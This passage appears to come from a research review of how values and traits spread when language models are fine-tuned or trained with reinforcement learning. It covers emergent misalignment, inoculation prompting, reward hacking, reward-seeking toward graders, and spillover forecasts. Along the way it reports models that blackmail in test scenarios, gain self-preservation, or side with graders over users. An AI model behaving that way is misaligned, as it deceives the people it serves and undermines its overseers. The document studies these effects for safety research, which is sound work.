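Cho and colleagues also added an object of known price to each sentence about an action, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with people's moral ratings of the action, but at only 0.30 with the logarithm of the object's price. Among newer commercial models, GPT-5.4 nano judged grammar almost independently of morality, but its economic ratings still correlated at 0.46 with moral worth. The price comparison is weaker than the grammar comparison because the researchers used retail prices as the standard instead of asking people to rate the objects.

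Intervening on the moral direction partly repaired both judgements. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between economic ratings and prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. To achieve this, Cho and colleagues had to reverse the direction:

h′ = h − 2(h · v)v

Reversal turns the earlier example of (3, 4) into (−3, 4). Ordinary ablation did not reliably change even the moral ratings. If moral worth simply added a fixed amount to each economic rating, reversing it should have produced the opposite error. The economic ratings improved instead, which suggests that the model stores moral information in several places and that reversing it in one layer cancelled some of what remained elsewhere.

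Moral content changed ratings of grammar and price, but grammar and price barely affected moral ratings. Models that had only been pretrained showed similar overlap in their activations, so later training can't be the only cause. Cho and colleagues suspect that emergent misalignment has the same origin but have not tested this. If they are right, training a model's moral judgements should change its other evaluations more than training those evaluations changes its moral judgements.

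### Preventing the change during training

Interventions during fine-tuning give better evidence of what a change depends on, because they can stop the change from forming. In *inoculation prompting*, researchers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction for the test. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

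The same method also reduced emergent misalignment. When the training data included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models trained on insecure code, on cheating at tasks or on unpopular tastes rarely became broadly misaligned. They still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the instruction. A control instruction did not help when it was worded similarly to an effective one but didn't mention flawed code.

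*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula for how much of the training signal an instruction accounts for:

A = log π₀(y | x, with the instruction) − log π₀(y | x, without it)

Suppose an answer appears 50% of the time in the training data and the original model gives it 1% of the time. The gap is log(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9. If the instruction raises the original model's rate to 40%, the gap falls to log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.2. The instruction accounts for the other 3.7, which leaves training much less of the gap to close by changing the model's general behaviour. Consistent with this, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that instructions that bring out a trait more strongly also prevent it better.

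Tan and colleagues could still bring the misconduct back with other instructions, including one that mentioned only the security of the model's code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculation, like the other two remedies mentioned earlier, left misalignment tied to particular contexts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the misconduct returned most strongly under the instructions that produced activations closest to those of the original inoculation prompt.

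Researchers can also change the activations directly. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* removes chosen directions while the model trains, so that training can't use them. In a similar experiment, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* removed the persona directions of Qwen2.5-14B throughout harmful fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

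This is strong evidence that broad misalignment depended on those directions in that model. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, so the intervention may have stopped it from learning from the training data at all. Removing the persona directions from the weight updates instead of the activations had no effect, apparently because training could produce the same activations by changing other weights.

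*Preventative steering* instead adds a trait's direction during fine-tuning. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) describes adding it at one layer while the model trains on examples of the trait. As with inoculation, the model already shows the trait, so training should change its weights less to produce it. Adding a direction and removing one can therefore both be sensible ways to prevent the same change.

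Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, looked for the words in the training text that contributed most to misalignment. They measured how much harmful medical training had raised the probability of each token in the answers, then trained new models on the same text but ignored the loss on the 40% of tokens with the largest rises. Misaligned answers fell from 8.6% to 0.4% in a small Llama model and from 4.5% to 0.1% in a small Qwen model. Ignoring the loss on a random 40% of tokens did not reliably reduce misaligned answers.

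Medical terms were rare among the most important tokens. In Llama, words expressing unjustified certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", were unusually common among them, even after the researchers adjusted for how predictable each word was. In Qwen, predictability explained most of the pattern. So confident wording may account for part of the effect, although nobody has checked whether the confidence signal that Jiang and colleagues found also rises.

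The masked models also learned the task less well, which may account for some of the protection. The tokens that Masud and Parvez masked tended to be the hardest to predict, so masking them removed more of the training signal than a random mask did. New examples of the bad advice were about twice as hard to predict for the masked Llama model as for the one trained on every token.

### Whether these results rule out chains

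Removing a shared feature should affect both the trained and untrained behaviours, whereas blocking the middle term of a chain should stop the spread but leave the trained behaviour in place.

| Intervention during fine-tuning | Broad misalignment | Trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on changes elsewhere | Prevented | Learned |
| Instruction to be a malicious assistant | Mostly prevented | Learned |
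| Persona directions removed | Prevented | Not learned |
| Loss ignored on the most affected tokens | Mostly prevented | Learned less well |

The results of removing the persona directions best fit a shared representation. The results with the KL penalty and the malicious instruction show that the narrow behaviour can exist without the broad one. A chain would also predict this, but these results are not evidence for a chain, because training may have found a different way to produce the narrow behaviour.

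The persona account is compatible with either explanation, because the model may have built its feature for a malicious character from learned links between sabotage and hostility. Ablation can identify the feature that carried the change, but researchers have to alter those links to find out whether they were necessary.

Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish, with one of those names in the instruction. With Bob's name, the model learned capitals as a general habit but not Spanish, as expected if it used what it had learned about Bob to account for the Spanish. His name limited the learning of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish did. Alice's name had a weaker effect on the learning of capitals.

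Teaching a model a new link could therefore change what later training spread to other conversations. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that learned links matter, but the links concerned style, and no value spread through them.

The internal evidence explains the spread of harmful behavior better than the spread of preferences. The studies of persona features examined models trained on bad advice, insecure code or strange tastes, not the cheese or sports models. A feature for malice explains why bad medical advice and hostility appear together, but not why a taste in cheese would affect politics. For the cheese experiment, the persona account supports the rival explanation that the model adopted the whole character of the assistant in the documents.

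## Whether the spread survives full training

Most of the experiments described so far briefly fine-tuned a finished model on one small dataset, sometimes with as few as 50 examples. Commercial training is far larger. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that developers now run reinforcement learning across about a million environments and generally use more computing power for it than for pretraining. Reflection AI's model Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks. That much further training could erase a value that spread after 50 examples, or it could cause other values to spread.

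### Documents about AI, followed by reasoning training

OpenAI tested whether the effects of midtraining last, using a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AI systems choose to behave well. A second copy trained on the same number of documents in which the AI systems behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened any effect of the documents.

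On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations, the three copies scored in the expected order. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from a safety textbook, which were slightly less related to the documents. OpenAI reports that the effects near the documents' subject tended to disappear with reasoning training. However, the score of the copy trained on bad behaviour rose during reinforcement learning and then fell, while the other two stayed level or fell slightly. The results are therefore better evidence that the effect weakened than that it disappeared completely.

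In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on documents scored about the same on five of the seven evaluations. Of the other two, the copy trained on good behaviour did better in a blackmail scenario, while the copy trained on bad behaviour did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. OpenAI also gave the models tools and tested whether they secretly broke rules or cheated on impossible coding tasks. On average, the three copies did not differ significantly.

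Both copies trained on documents did at least as well as the third copy on every conversation test, even though one of them had read only about bad behaviour. If that copy had picked up the behaviour, it should have scored lower than the third. OpenAI suggests that the documents made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. If so, the change would resemble drift, since documents with opposite messages had similar effects. OpenAI ran each condition once and tried only one kind of document, so these results don't rule out lasting effects from other kinds.

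### Why another midtraining study found a large effect

Li and colleagues got a very different result from documents about self-preservation, which helped reduce harmful actions by Qwen2.5-32B from 68% to 5%. The two studies differed in several ways:

| | OpenAI | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Stories and articles about fictional AI systems | Explanations of the model's own spec |
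| Later training | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, with reinforcement learning | Conversations that follow the spec |
| Main tests | Many kinds of conduct | Harm by an email agent facing replacement |
| Model | About the size of o4-mini | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B |

The amount of text probably doesn't explain the disagreement. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning, they used 41 million tokens of documents, about an eighth of OpenAI's total.

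The later training is a better explanation. Li and colleagues combined their documents with examples of the recommended conduct. OpenAI's experiment included no such examples, because the training that followed its documents was on other subjects.

The tests also differed in how close they were to the documents. OpenAI adapted its blackmail scenario from the same 2025 research that Li and colleagues used for their email tests. That scenario was the only conversation test on which good documents led to clearly better conduct than bad ones. The two studies therefore found an effect in the same direction on their most similar tests.

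Neither study shows whether the combined method would survive long reasoning training. Li and colleagues varied the amount of fine-tuning from 1,250 to 80,000 examples and found that the documents helped at every size. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B reached the same result with about one-fortieth as much fine-tuning data. But for Qwen3-32B, a large amount of fine-tuning with written reasoning worked almost as well without the documents. Both versions took almost no harmful actions, so the test could no longer distinguish them. To test survival directly, researchers could run both of Li and colleagues' stages, then OpenAI's reinforcement learning, and then repeat the email test.

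### Whether later training erases a taught value

The subject of later training may matter, as well as its length. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been midtrained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 coding examples. A separate model then scored the copies' answers to questions about animals and to broader moral questions.

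| Model | Animal questions in English | Broader moral questions in English |
|---|---|---|
| After midtraining only | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| After helpfulness fine-tuning | 35.7% | 46.4% |
| After coding fine-tuning | 65.2% | 71.9% |

Compassion fell after training on helpfulness but not after training on code. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness and compassion use overlapping representations, so training on helpfulness disturbs compassion more than training on code does. Compassion was also lower after helpfulness training than after code training on animal questions in other languages, although all the fine-tuning was in English, so the effect doesn't depend only on English wording.

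Reinforcement learning weakened the value even when the training was on code. On 114 animal questions in several languages, the midtrained model scored about 44%, based on combining its separate English and non-English results. The score fell to 15.4% in a run that trained for helpfulness and to 30.3% in a run that trained on code. The two runs used different models to score answers during training, which could explain part of the gap between them.

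The experiment has no Llama model trained without the compassion documents, so it can't show that fine-tuning specifically removed what the model learned from them. Helpfulness training might lower any model's score. Here it reduced scores on broader moral questions and lowered the score on the animal benchmark's control questions by 33 percentage points, which suggests a more general decline. Applying the same fine-tuning to an ordinary Llama model would separate a general decline from a specific loss of what the documents added, much as Baines and colleagues' interaction separated the effects for the cheeses.

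### Small patterns that survive in large datasets

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found several narrow lessons that persisted even when the training dataset was large and varied. The paper uses the term "chunky" because developers assemble their data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, and a model can also learn accidental patterns within a chunk.

Researchers traced several such patterns in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. About 11,000 of its training prompts teach the model to challenge users' mistakes. In roughly 250 of these, the user asks when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The finished model sometimes also denied that people had invented things they did invent, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

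To test the cause, Murray and colleagues retrained models with different numbers of these examples. Removing false inventions or adding true ones reduced the mistaken denials, as did removing the rest of the dataset about challenging users. A general habit of contradicting people therefore contributed to a narrow error about inventions, which is closer to a trait spreading than to a model memorising one phrase.

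Other patterns had no connection with values. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, with 85% of those uses in one coding dataset, and the model sometimes answered formally worded questions about language with code. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of prompts used LaTeX, a system for formatting equations, compared with 0.07% in the others. Most of the answers in that dataset used a Python library that the finished model can't run.

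When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other math questions without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often and made more mistakes. This habit persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to math problems. Training a model on a task therefore does not always remove a habit that makes it worse at that task.

Murray and colleagues also built an automated search for such failures and applied it to commercial models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 52% of the prompts the search produced led the model to contradict the user without justification, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The prompts were selected for causing failures, so these figures are not failure rates in ordinary use. The developers' data is private, so the researchers couldn't confirm what caused the failures.

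Removing the training examples that show an unwanted trait does not always remove the trait. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. The model sometimes confused dates and resorted to blackmail in an artificial test. They traced both traits largely to the "teacher" model that had written the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, rewriting the answers with a different model removed the traits, while deleting the prompts did not. Possibly the remaining answers still carried the traits, and the new teacher's answers counteracted them. This resembles subliminal learning, but they could not identify the examples responsible.

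### Broad changes from reinforcement learning

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported broader misalignment in models that had learned to reward hack. Murray and colleagues cite it as a case of emergent misalignment that arose without deliberately corrupted fine-tuning data. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute study of the effect outside a commercial training system, with public code and models. The "(Some)" in the title suggests that the result was partial.

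Developers can also use reinforcement learning to spread traits they want. OpenAI added a small amount of data about honesty, fairness, openness to correction and similar traits to a realistic training run. The data consisted of conversations about health, law, education and other subjects, which often involved pressure or competing incentives. The trained model improved on a range of alignment tests.

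Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model improved on subjects the training didn't cover and was harder to push into a harmful role. Two other models changed much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models, or that the models had little room to improve.

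These results show that behaviour can generalise to new subjects after reinforcement learning, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's weak midtraining result reflects a general limit on spread. They are not evidence of a chain, however, because the training rewarded the traits directly and in many settings.

### How reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait it doesn't reward

Any trait that is more common in the answers that reinforcement learning strengthens will become more common too. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait changes between generations:

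ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is a score for how strongly an answer shows the trait, T is the model's average score, and ω is an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The full equation has a second term for cases where a given answer's score changes, which might happen if researchers measure the trait from activations. That term is zero for traits they can read directly from the text.

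Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers sound confident but only 20% of the wrong ones do. Overall, 40% sound confident. An update raises the share of correct answers to 60%, so ω is 1.2 for correct answers and 0.8 for wrong ones. The share of confident answers becomes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 44%. It rises by 4 percentage points, which equals the covariance, even though the grader never rewarded confidence. If confidence had been equally common in correct and wrong answers, the share of confident answers would not have changed.

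Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The model answered arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint, and the reward depended only on whether its answer was correct. The share of correct hints varied from 10% to 90% across training runs. To measure sycophancy, they gave the trained models two different wrong hints for the same question and checked whether the answers followed the hints. The sum of the covariances from all the updates closely matched the measured change in sycophancy.

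This agreement shows that the researchers could estimate the terms accurately, but it doesn't show why the trait changed. The Price equation is true by definition, so it would hold whether the change came from a chain, a shared representation or drift. ω is measured after the update and includes the effects of all of them. To make a prediction, a researcher needs a further assumption about which answers will gain probability.

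One simple assumption is that an answer's probability changes in proportion to the weight that GRPO gives it. The equation then becomes

ΔT ≈ c × Cov(R, s) / σ_R

where R is the reward, σ_R is its standard deviation and c depends on the learning rate and other settings. In the example, the covariance between correctness and confidence is 0.1 and σ_R is 0.5. With c at 0.2, the predicted increase is again 0.04.

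If the trait is the reward itself, the formula reduces to c × σ_R. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of this form, which implies that learning slows as answers become equally good. When half the answers are correct, σ_R is 0.5, but when 99% are correct, it is about 0.1. Beam's developers fitted the constant on one run and then predicted the gains in 318 runs. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. They also used a related equation to predict which unwanted behaviours would grow or shrink under different rewards, using only measurements from before reinforcement learning. These predictions helped them reduce unnecessary formatting and heavily templated answers.

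Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a trait that no answer shows, and it may strengthen a very rare trait in some runs but not others. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzles in which the best action was rare. In each run, the model learned the action everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether it learned the action was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action would succeed. When that number was about 35, the odds were even.

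For example, if a successful action appears in 0.1% of answers and each group has eight answers, about 0.8% of groups will contain it. It would take roughly 4,400 groups to get 35 successes on average. Midtraining might therefore have a lasting effect by making a rare behaviour common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen, but it could also have none if the later tasks never reward that behaviour, as may have happened in OpenAI's experiment.

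This kind of spread is closer to ordinary conditioning than to a chain of associations. The confident tone is part of the rewarded answer, so no intermediate association is needed to link it to the reward. But if the tone then appears in conversations unlike those in training, something else must explain why.

### Varied training and the pursuit of reward

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments about them quantitatively. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader wants and doing it.

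Suppose a developer divides 10,000 updates equally among 1,000 environments. Only ten updates can reinforce a trick that works in just one environment, while all 10,000 can reinforce a strategy that works everywhere. With a single environment, every update could reinforce either one, and whichever was more common at the start would have the advantage. Varied training can therefore favour a general strategy even if the model rarely uses it at first.

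*Physics of RL* explores this argument in a simplified mathematical model. Reasoning about reward can still dominate when it is rarer at the start, if training is varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is almost a straight line when initial frequency and training variety are plotted on logarithmic scales. If its slope were −1, reasoning that was ten times rarer would need ten times as much variety. This gives a reason to expect reward-seeking, but a simplified model can't show how often real training produces it.

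*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for reward-seeking in real models. The researchers used synthetic documents to teach models that the grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. If the documents had said only that the grader preferred one way of writing loops in code, for example, a model might have assumed that users preferred it too and adopted the style to help them. The researchers taught these conflicting preferences to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

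This experiment comes closest to a chain of any in realistic training. Reinforcement learning first gives value to the grader's approval (X), documents then connect a behaviour (A) with that approval, and the researchers test the behaviour. Second-order conditioning follows the same order. The contrast with users' wishes makes the result hard to attribute to a general willingness to follow whatever the documents recommend. Even so, the model may reason at each choice that the grader would approve, without coming to value the behaviour itself.

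The effect may depend on the model or its training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. If the prediction about varied training is right, Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to make reward-seeking worthwhile. Repeating the test on models that had the same amount of reinforcement learning in different numbers of environments would show whether variety matters.

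## What predicts which values move together

A developer who could predict which values move together could change the training data before a model picked up an unwanted value. Researchers have based such predictions on other training runs, theories of personality and the data itself. Hunter and colleagues made the broadest comparison, measuring how training a model towards each of 24 propensities changed the other 23.

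### How to measure spillover

The 24 propensities include kind ones such as cooperation and caring about animals, harmful ones such as spitefulness and power-seeking, and styles of reasoning such as weighing probabilities. For each propensity, the researchers prepared 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions, and a language model scored every answer from 0 to 100. They also scored each propensity's sample answers on the other 23, and replaced questions whose answers clearly differed on more than one unintended propensity.

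The researchers used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the same model before its training as an assistant, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters. They raised each propensity with a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, SFT on 50 examples, or GRPO using the propensity's score as the reward. Some methods suited only two of the models, which left 240 combinations.

The spillover from a trained propensity A to another propensity B is

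S(A → B) = L(B, after raising A) − L(B, original model)

L(B) = average of log( p / (1 − p) ) / σ, with p = (s + 0.5) / 101

Here, s is the score of one answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms for B across the original and changed models. A spillover of 1 means B rose by one standard deviation. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 50 to 60 increases the logarithm by 0.40, while a rise from 89 to 99 increases it by 2.14.

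The other propensities typically changed about a quarter as much as the target did (median ratio 0.27). Runs that changed the target more also tended to change the others more (correlation 0.45). The researchers left out 24 runs that failed to change their own target. These included SFT on agreeableness, care for users and care for animals in both models that were already assistants, so there is less evidence about what happens when training makes an assistant kinder.

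### Which predictions came closest

Hunter and colleagues scored each prediction by its *rank correlation* with the measured spillover. This is 1 if the prediction puts all the changes in the right order and 0 if it is no better than a random order. For SFT, the results were:

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt that asks the same model for A | 0.58 |
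| Drift (the average change in B after training on other propensities) | 0.58 |
| GRPO on the same model | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 at best |
| Training on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | about 0.24 |
| Symmetry (the effect of training B on A) | 0.18 |

Most of the measurements were better predictors than Claude's forecasts. Claude could read the test questions and scoring rules, and the researchers gave it a different theory of generalisation in each condition, except for one with no theory. It did best when told to assume subliminal transmission or when given no theory, but the differences between the leading conditions were within the margin of error, so none of the theories clearly improved on its unaided forecasts.

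To make predictions from human psychology, Claude matched the propensities to traits that psychologists measure in people and assumed the propensities would move together as those traits do. This worked moderately well for changes in narcissism and power-seeking but not at all for self-preservation, which has no clear human counterpart in personality research.

System prompts are the most useful of these predictors in practice, because a developer can try one in minutes. That they predict well suggests that many of the links between propensities exist before fine-tuning. But they could also predict well because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the training answers, apparently from similar instructions. If an instruction to be cooperative also makes Claude more compliant, the answers will show both traits, and fine-tuning will teach both directly.

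The same problem affects the best predictor, since all three models learned from the same answers. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers that other models had written without any target propensity. Llama's propensities moved towards those of the writer, with a correlation of 0.90 when the writer was Qwen3-8B and 0.71 when it was GPT-4.1 mini. The correlation for Nemotron was 0.38, no better than chance. The score of 0.71 may therefore partly reflect what the answers contain. Training the models on answers by different writers would show how much of the agreement remains.

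All the scores come from a single run of each combination, so some of their variation is noise that nothing could have predicted. They also come from one judge model, although a second model that rescored 1,200 answers agreed closely with it (0.92).

### How much of the pattern is drift

Drift predicted spillover as well as system prompts did, without using any information about A. In Qwen3.5-9B, much of this drift moved the model back towards its state before it became an assistant. Across the 24 propensities, the average change correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the pre-assistant version and the assistant. Allowing for a general pull towards the middle of the scale reduced the correlation to 0.72.

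Drift does not explain everything. Hunter and colleagues also looked for groups of propensities that changed together, after first subtracting each method's average effect. The same three groups appeared in all three models:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk, power-seeking and sycophancy;
- agreeableness and care for users and animals, with punitiveness and spitefulness moving the other way;
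- honesty and humility, cooperation, and rule-based ethics.

Activation measurements gave little support to the natural explanation that a shared internal feature underlies each group. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers measured how training on each of 24 propensities shifted a Qwen model's activations on neutral prompts. A component common to all the runs made up about half the length of each shift. After they removed it, the shifts for propensities that should have been opposites were no more opposed than those for random pairs, and only one of that version's six behavioural groups, empathy, reappeared in the activations. This is weak evidence against shared features, because neutral prompts might not activate the relevant ones.

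### Wanted traits that raised unwanted ones

Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations and punitiveness by 0.62, on average across the three models. It lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. All four changes are the opposite of what we would expect from human personality research. Perhaps the training examples taught the models to go along with whoever was asking.

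Some of the rise in harmful compliance after cooperation training is probably general drift from fine-tuning, because the average SFT run on Qwen3.5-9B raised harmful compliance by 0.56. A developer who trained only for cooperation might attribute the whole increase to cooperation.

Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest rise in a harmful trait from any of the benign targets. This result agrees with Chua and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-4.1 sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down after it was trained to call itself conscious. But self-preservation was also the harmful trait that benign training raised most often. Training for rule-based ethics raised it by 0.57, so part of the rise from claiming sentience may be an effect of benign training in general.

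Training for certainty lowered agreeableness by 2.2, an even larger change. The judge may simply have scored firm answers as less agreeable. If the change goes beyond tone, a developer who wanted a more decisive model could get a much less considerate one.

### Effects that run in one direction

Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Such differences were common after SFT, so the effect of training one trait on another was a poor predictor of the reverse effect. This means a developer can't reliably find out which good traits are risky by training a model to be bad and seeing what else changes. After GRPO, effects in the two directions were much more symmetrical, with a correlation of 0.56.

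Two traits that depend on one feature should each move the other, but drift can hide this symmetry, so one-way effects don't rule out a shared representation. Suppose that training either of two traits, A and B, raises the other by 0.3 through a link between them, while drift raises B by 0.6 and lowers A by 0.9. Training A then changes B by +0.9, and training B changes A by −0.6. To test for symmetry, researchers would have to subtract the drift in each trait first.

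The difference between SFT and GRPO is also a problem for the persona selection model, in which training selects a character whose traits come as a set. If the target trait alone determined that character, the training method should matter less.

### Values taught through preference data

*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) used existing preference data instead of writing examples for each trait. Arora, Schluter and colleagues had a language model list the values expressed in every answer in four public datasets. For each of 15 values, they selected pairs in which only one answer expressed the value and marked that answer as preferred. They then used DPO to train eight models of 8 to 13 billion weights towards each value.

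The 15 values were empathy, creativity, honesty, curiosity, fairness, personalisation, legality, engagement, privacy, open-mindedness, humour, justice, discretion, deception and violence. The researchers gave the trained models 6,360 writing tasks on political issues and counted the values in their answers. Models taught creativity often expressed innovation, those taught justice expressed fairness, and those taught honesty expressed respect and transparency.

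They also measured how often the models refused harmful requests. Empathy, honesty, legality and privacy raised the refusal rate, while violence and deception lowered it, and creativity lowered it even more. All 15 values made the models validate users more and use more empathetic language, which looks more like general drift than links between particular values. Training on neutral preference pairs would help test this.

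The pairs of related values are weak evidence of propagation, because the training answers usually expressed several values at once. Llama 3.3 70B found about five of the listed values in each preferred answer. An answer about justice may well mention fairness, and DPO then rewards both.

The main results also combine training with a system prompt that tells the model to express the value. In the assistant version of Mistral, the target value appeared in 2.8% of answers at first, 4.5% after training alone, 42.9% with the prompt alone and 48.8% with both. For models that were already assistants, the experiment therefore mostly measures which values they express together when told to express one. Training had more effect on models that had only been pretrained. In the pretrained version of Mistral, training alone raised the rate from 1.6% to 10.5%, and the prompt alone had almost no effect.

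### Predictions from the training data

Anthropic's persona vectors provide a way to predict a change without training anything. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, which compares the activations for each training answer with those for the answer the model would have given by itself. The prediction is the average difference along the trait's direction:

predicted change = average of (h_data − h_own) · v

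If the activations are (3, 4) for the training answer and (1, 5) for the model's own answer, and v is (1, 0), that example contributes 2. Researchers can use the same measure to find examples that are likely to shift a trait, including some that ordinary content filters miss.

The method assumes that the direction keeps its meaning during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some support for this. It examined four traits in OLMo 3 and found that their directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished assistant.

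*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* applied the idea to 265 values in Olmo 3 and other models. The researchers ranked the values by how far the data lay along each value's direction, then compared this ranking with the changes after training. They also tried gradients, which show which way each example would push the activations, and text embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a separate model that summarise a text's meaning.

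Most of the correlations were positive. Activations were the most consistent predictor and worked better for DPO, while embeddings worked better for SFT. Embeddings failed on a dataset of faulty code whose text looked like harmless programming. Activations still gave a moderate correlation there. A random 1% of the data gave much the same predictions as the whole set.

The researchers nevertheless call their results somewhat inconclusive and suspect that their approximations were too simple. One factor also accounts for many of the changes. Models that refuse more requests score higher on a group of safety-related values. The researchers rewrote the test to avoid refusals, but the values still tended to move together. The value directions also had a large common component that separated safe from unsafe values. A method could therefore rank many values correctly just by predicting whether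 the model would become more cautious.

The method also failed on a preference dataset meant to make models harmless. The dataset's preferred answers were safer than its rejected ones, so the method predicted that training would make Olmo safer. Olmo became less safe, because even the preferred answers were less safe than those it would have written itself. The effect of training therefore depends on how the data compares with the model's existing behaviour, as well as on how the two answers in each pair differ.

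*Anatomy of Post-Training* looks for unwanted lessons by testing which sparse autoencoder features separate preferred from rejected answers. It reports that Dolci, the data used for Olmo's DPO stage, weakened a model's resistance to jailbreaks. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also reports that Olmo became less safe during DPO. In a controlled test, Llama 3.1 8B adopted a trait such as formality or overconfidence after answers to just 5% of the prompts in each of two training stages were rewritten to show it.

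Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict preferences that pass through apparently unrelated text. They averaged the original model's activations over the training data and added the result to its activations while it answered questions about its favourites. The table gives the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each target:

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
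|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The prediction for Reagan had the right direction but was far too small, and the one for New York had the wrong direction. Training on ordinary text also reduced answers naming New York, to 0.8%, so drift apparently overwhelmed any preference in the data. Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the added activations and reported the best result, so the close matches are weaker evidence than forecasts fixed in advance would be.

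### Forecasts of unwanted behaviour

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 prediction questions. Each question asks whether fine-tuning one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets will increase one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy. An increase counts only if it exceeds the drift that harmless training causes in that model, so a forecaster can't succeed by predicting drift alone.

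The researchers measured success by the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case that occurred than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Four signals combined by a simple statistical model | 0.80 |
| Leading models shown how weaker models had changed | 0.72–0.76 |
| A model trained to forecast | 0.68 |
| Leading models asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
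| The model that would receive the training | 0.45 |

The order resembles that in the spillover experiment. Results from other models helped, while models predicted their own changes poorly.

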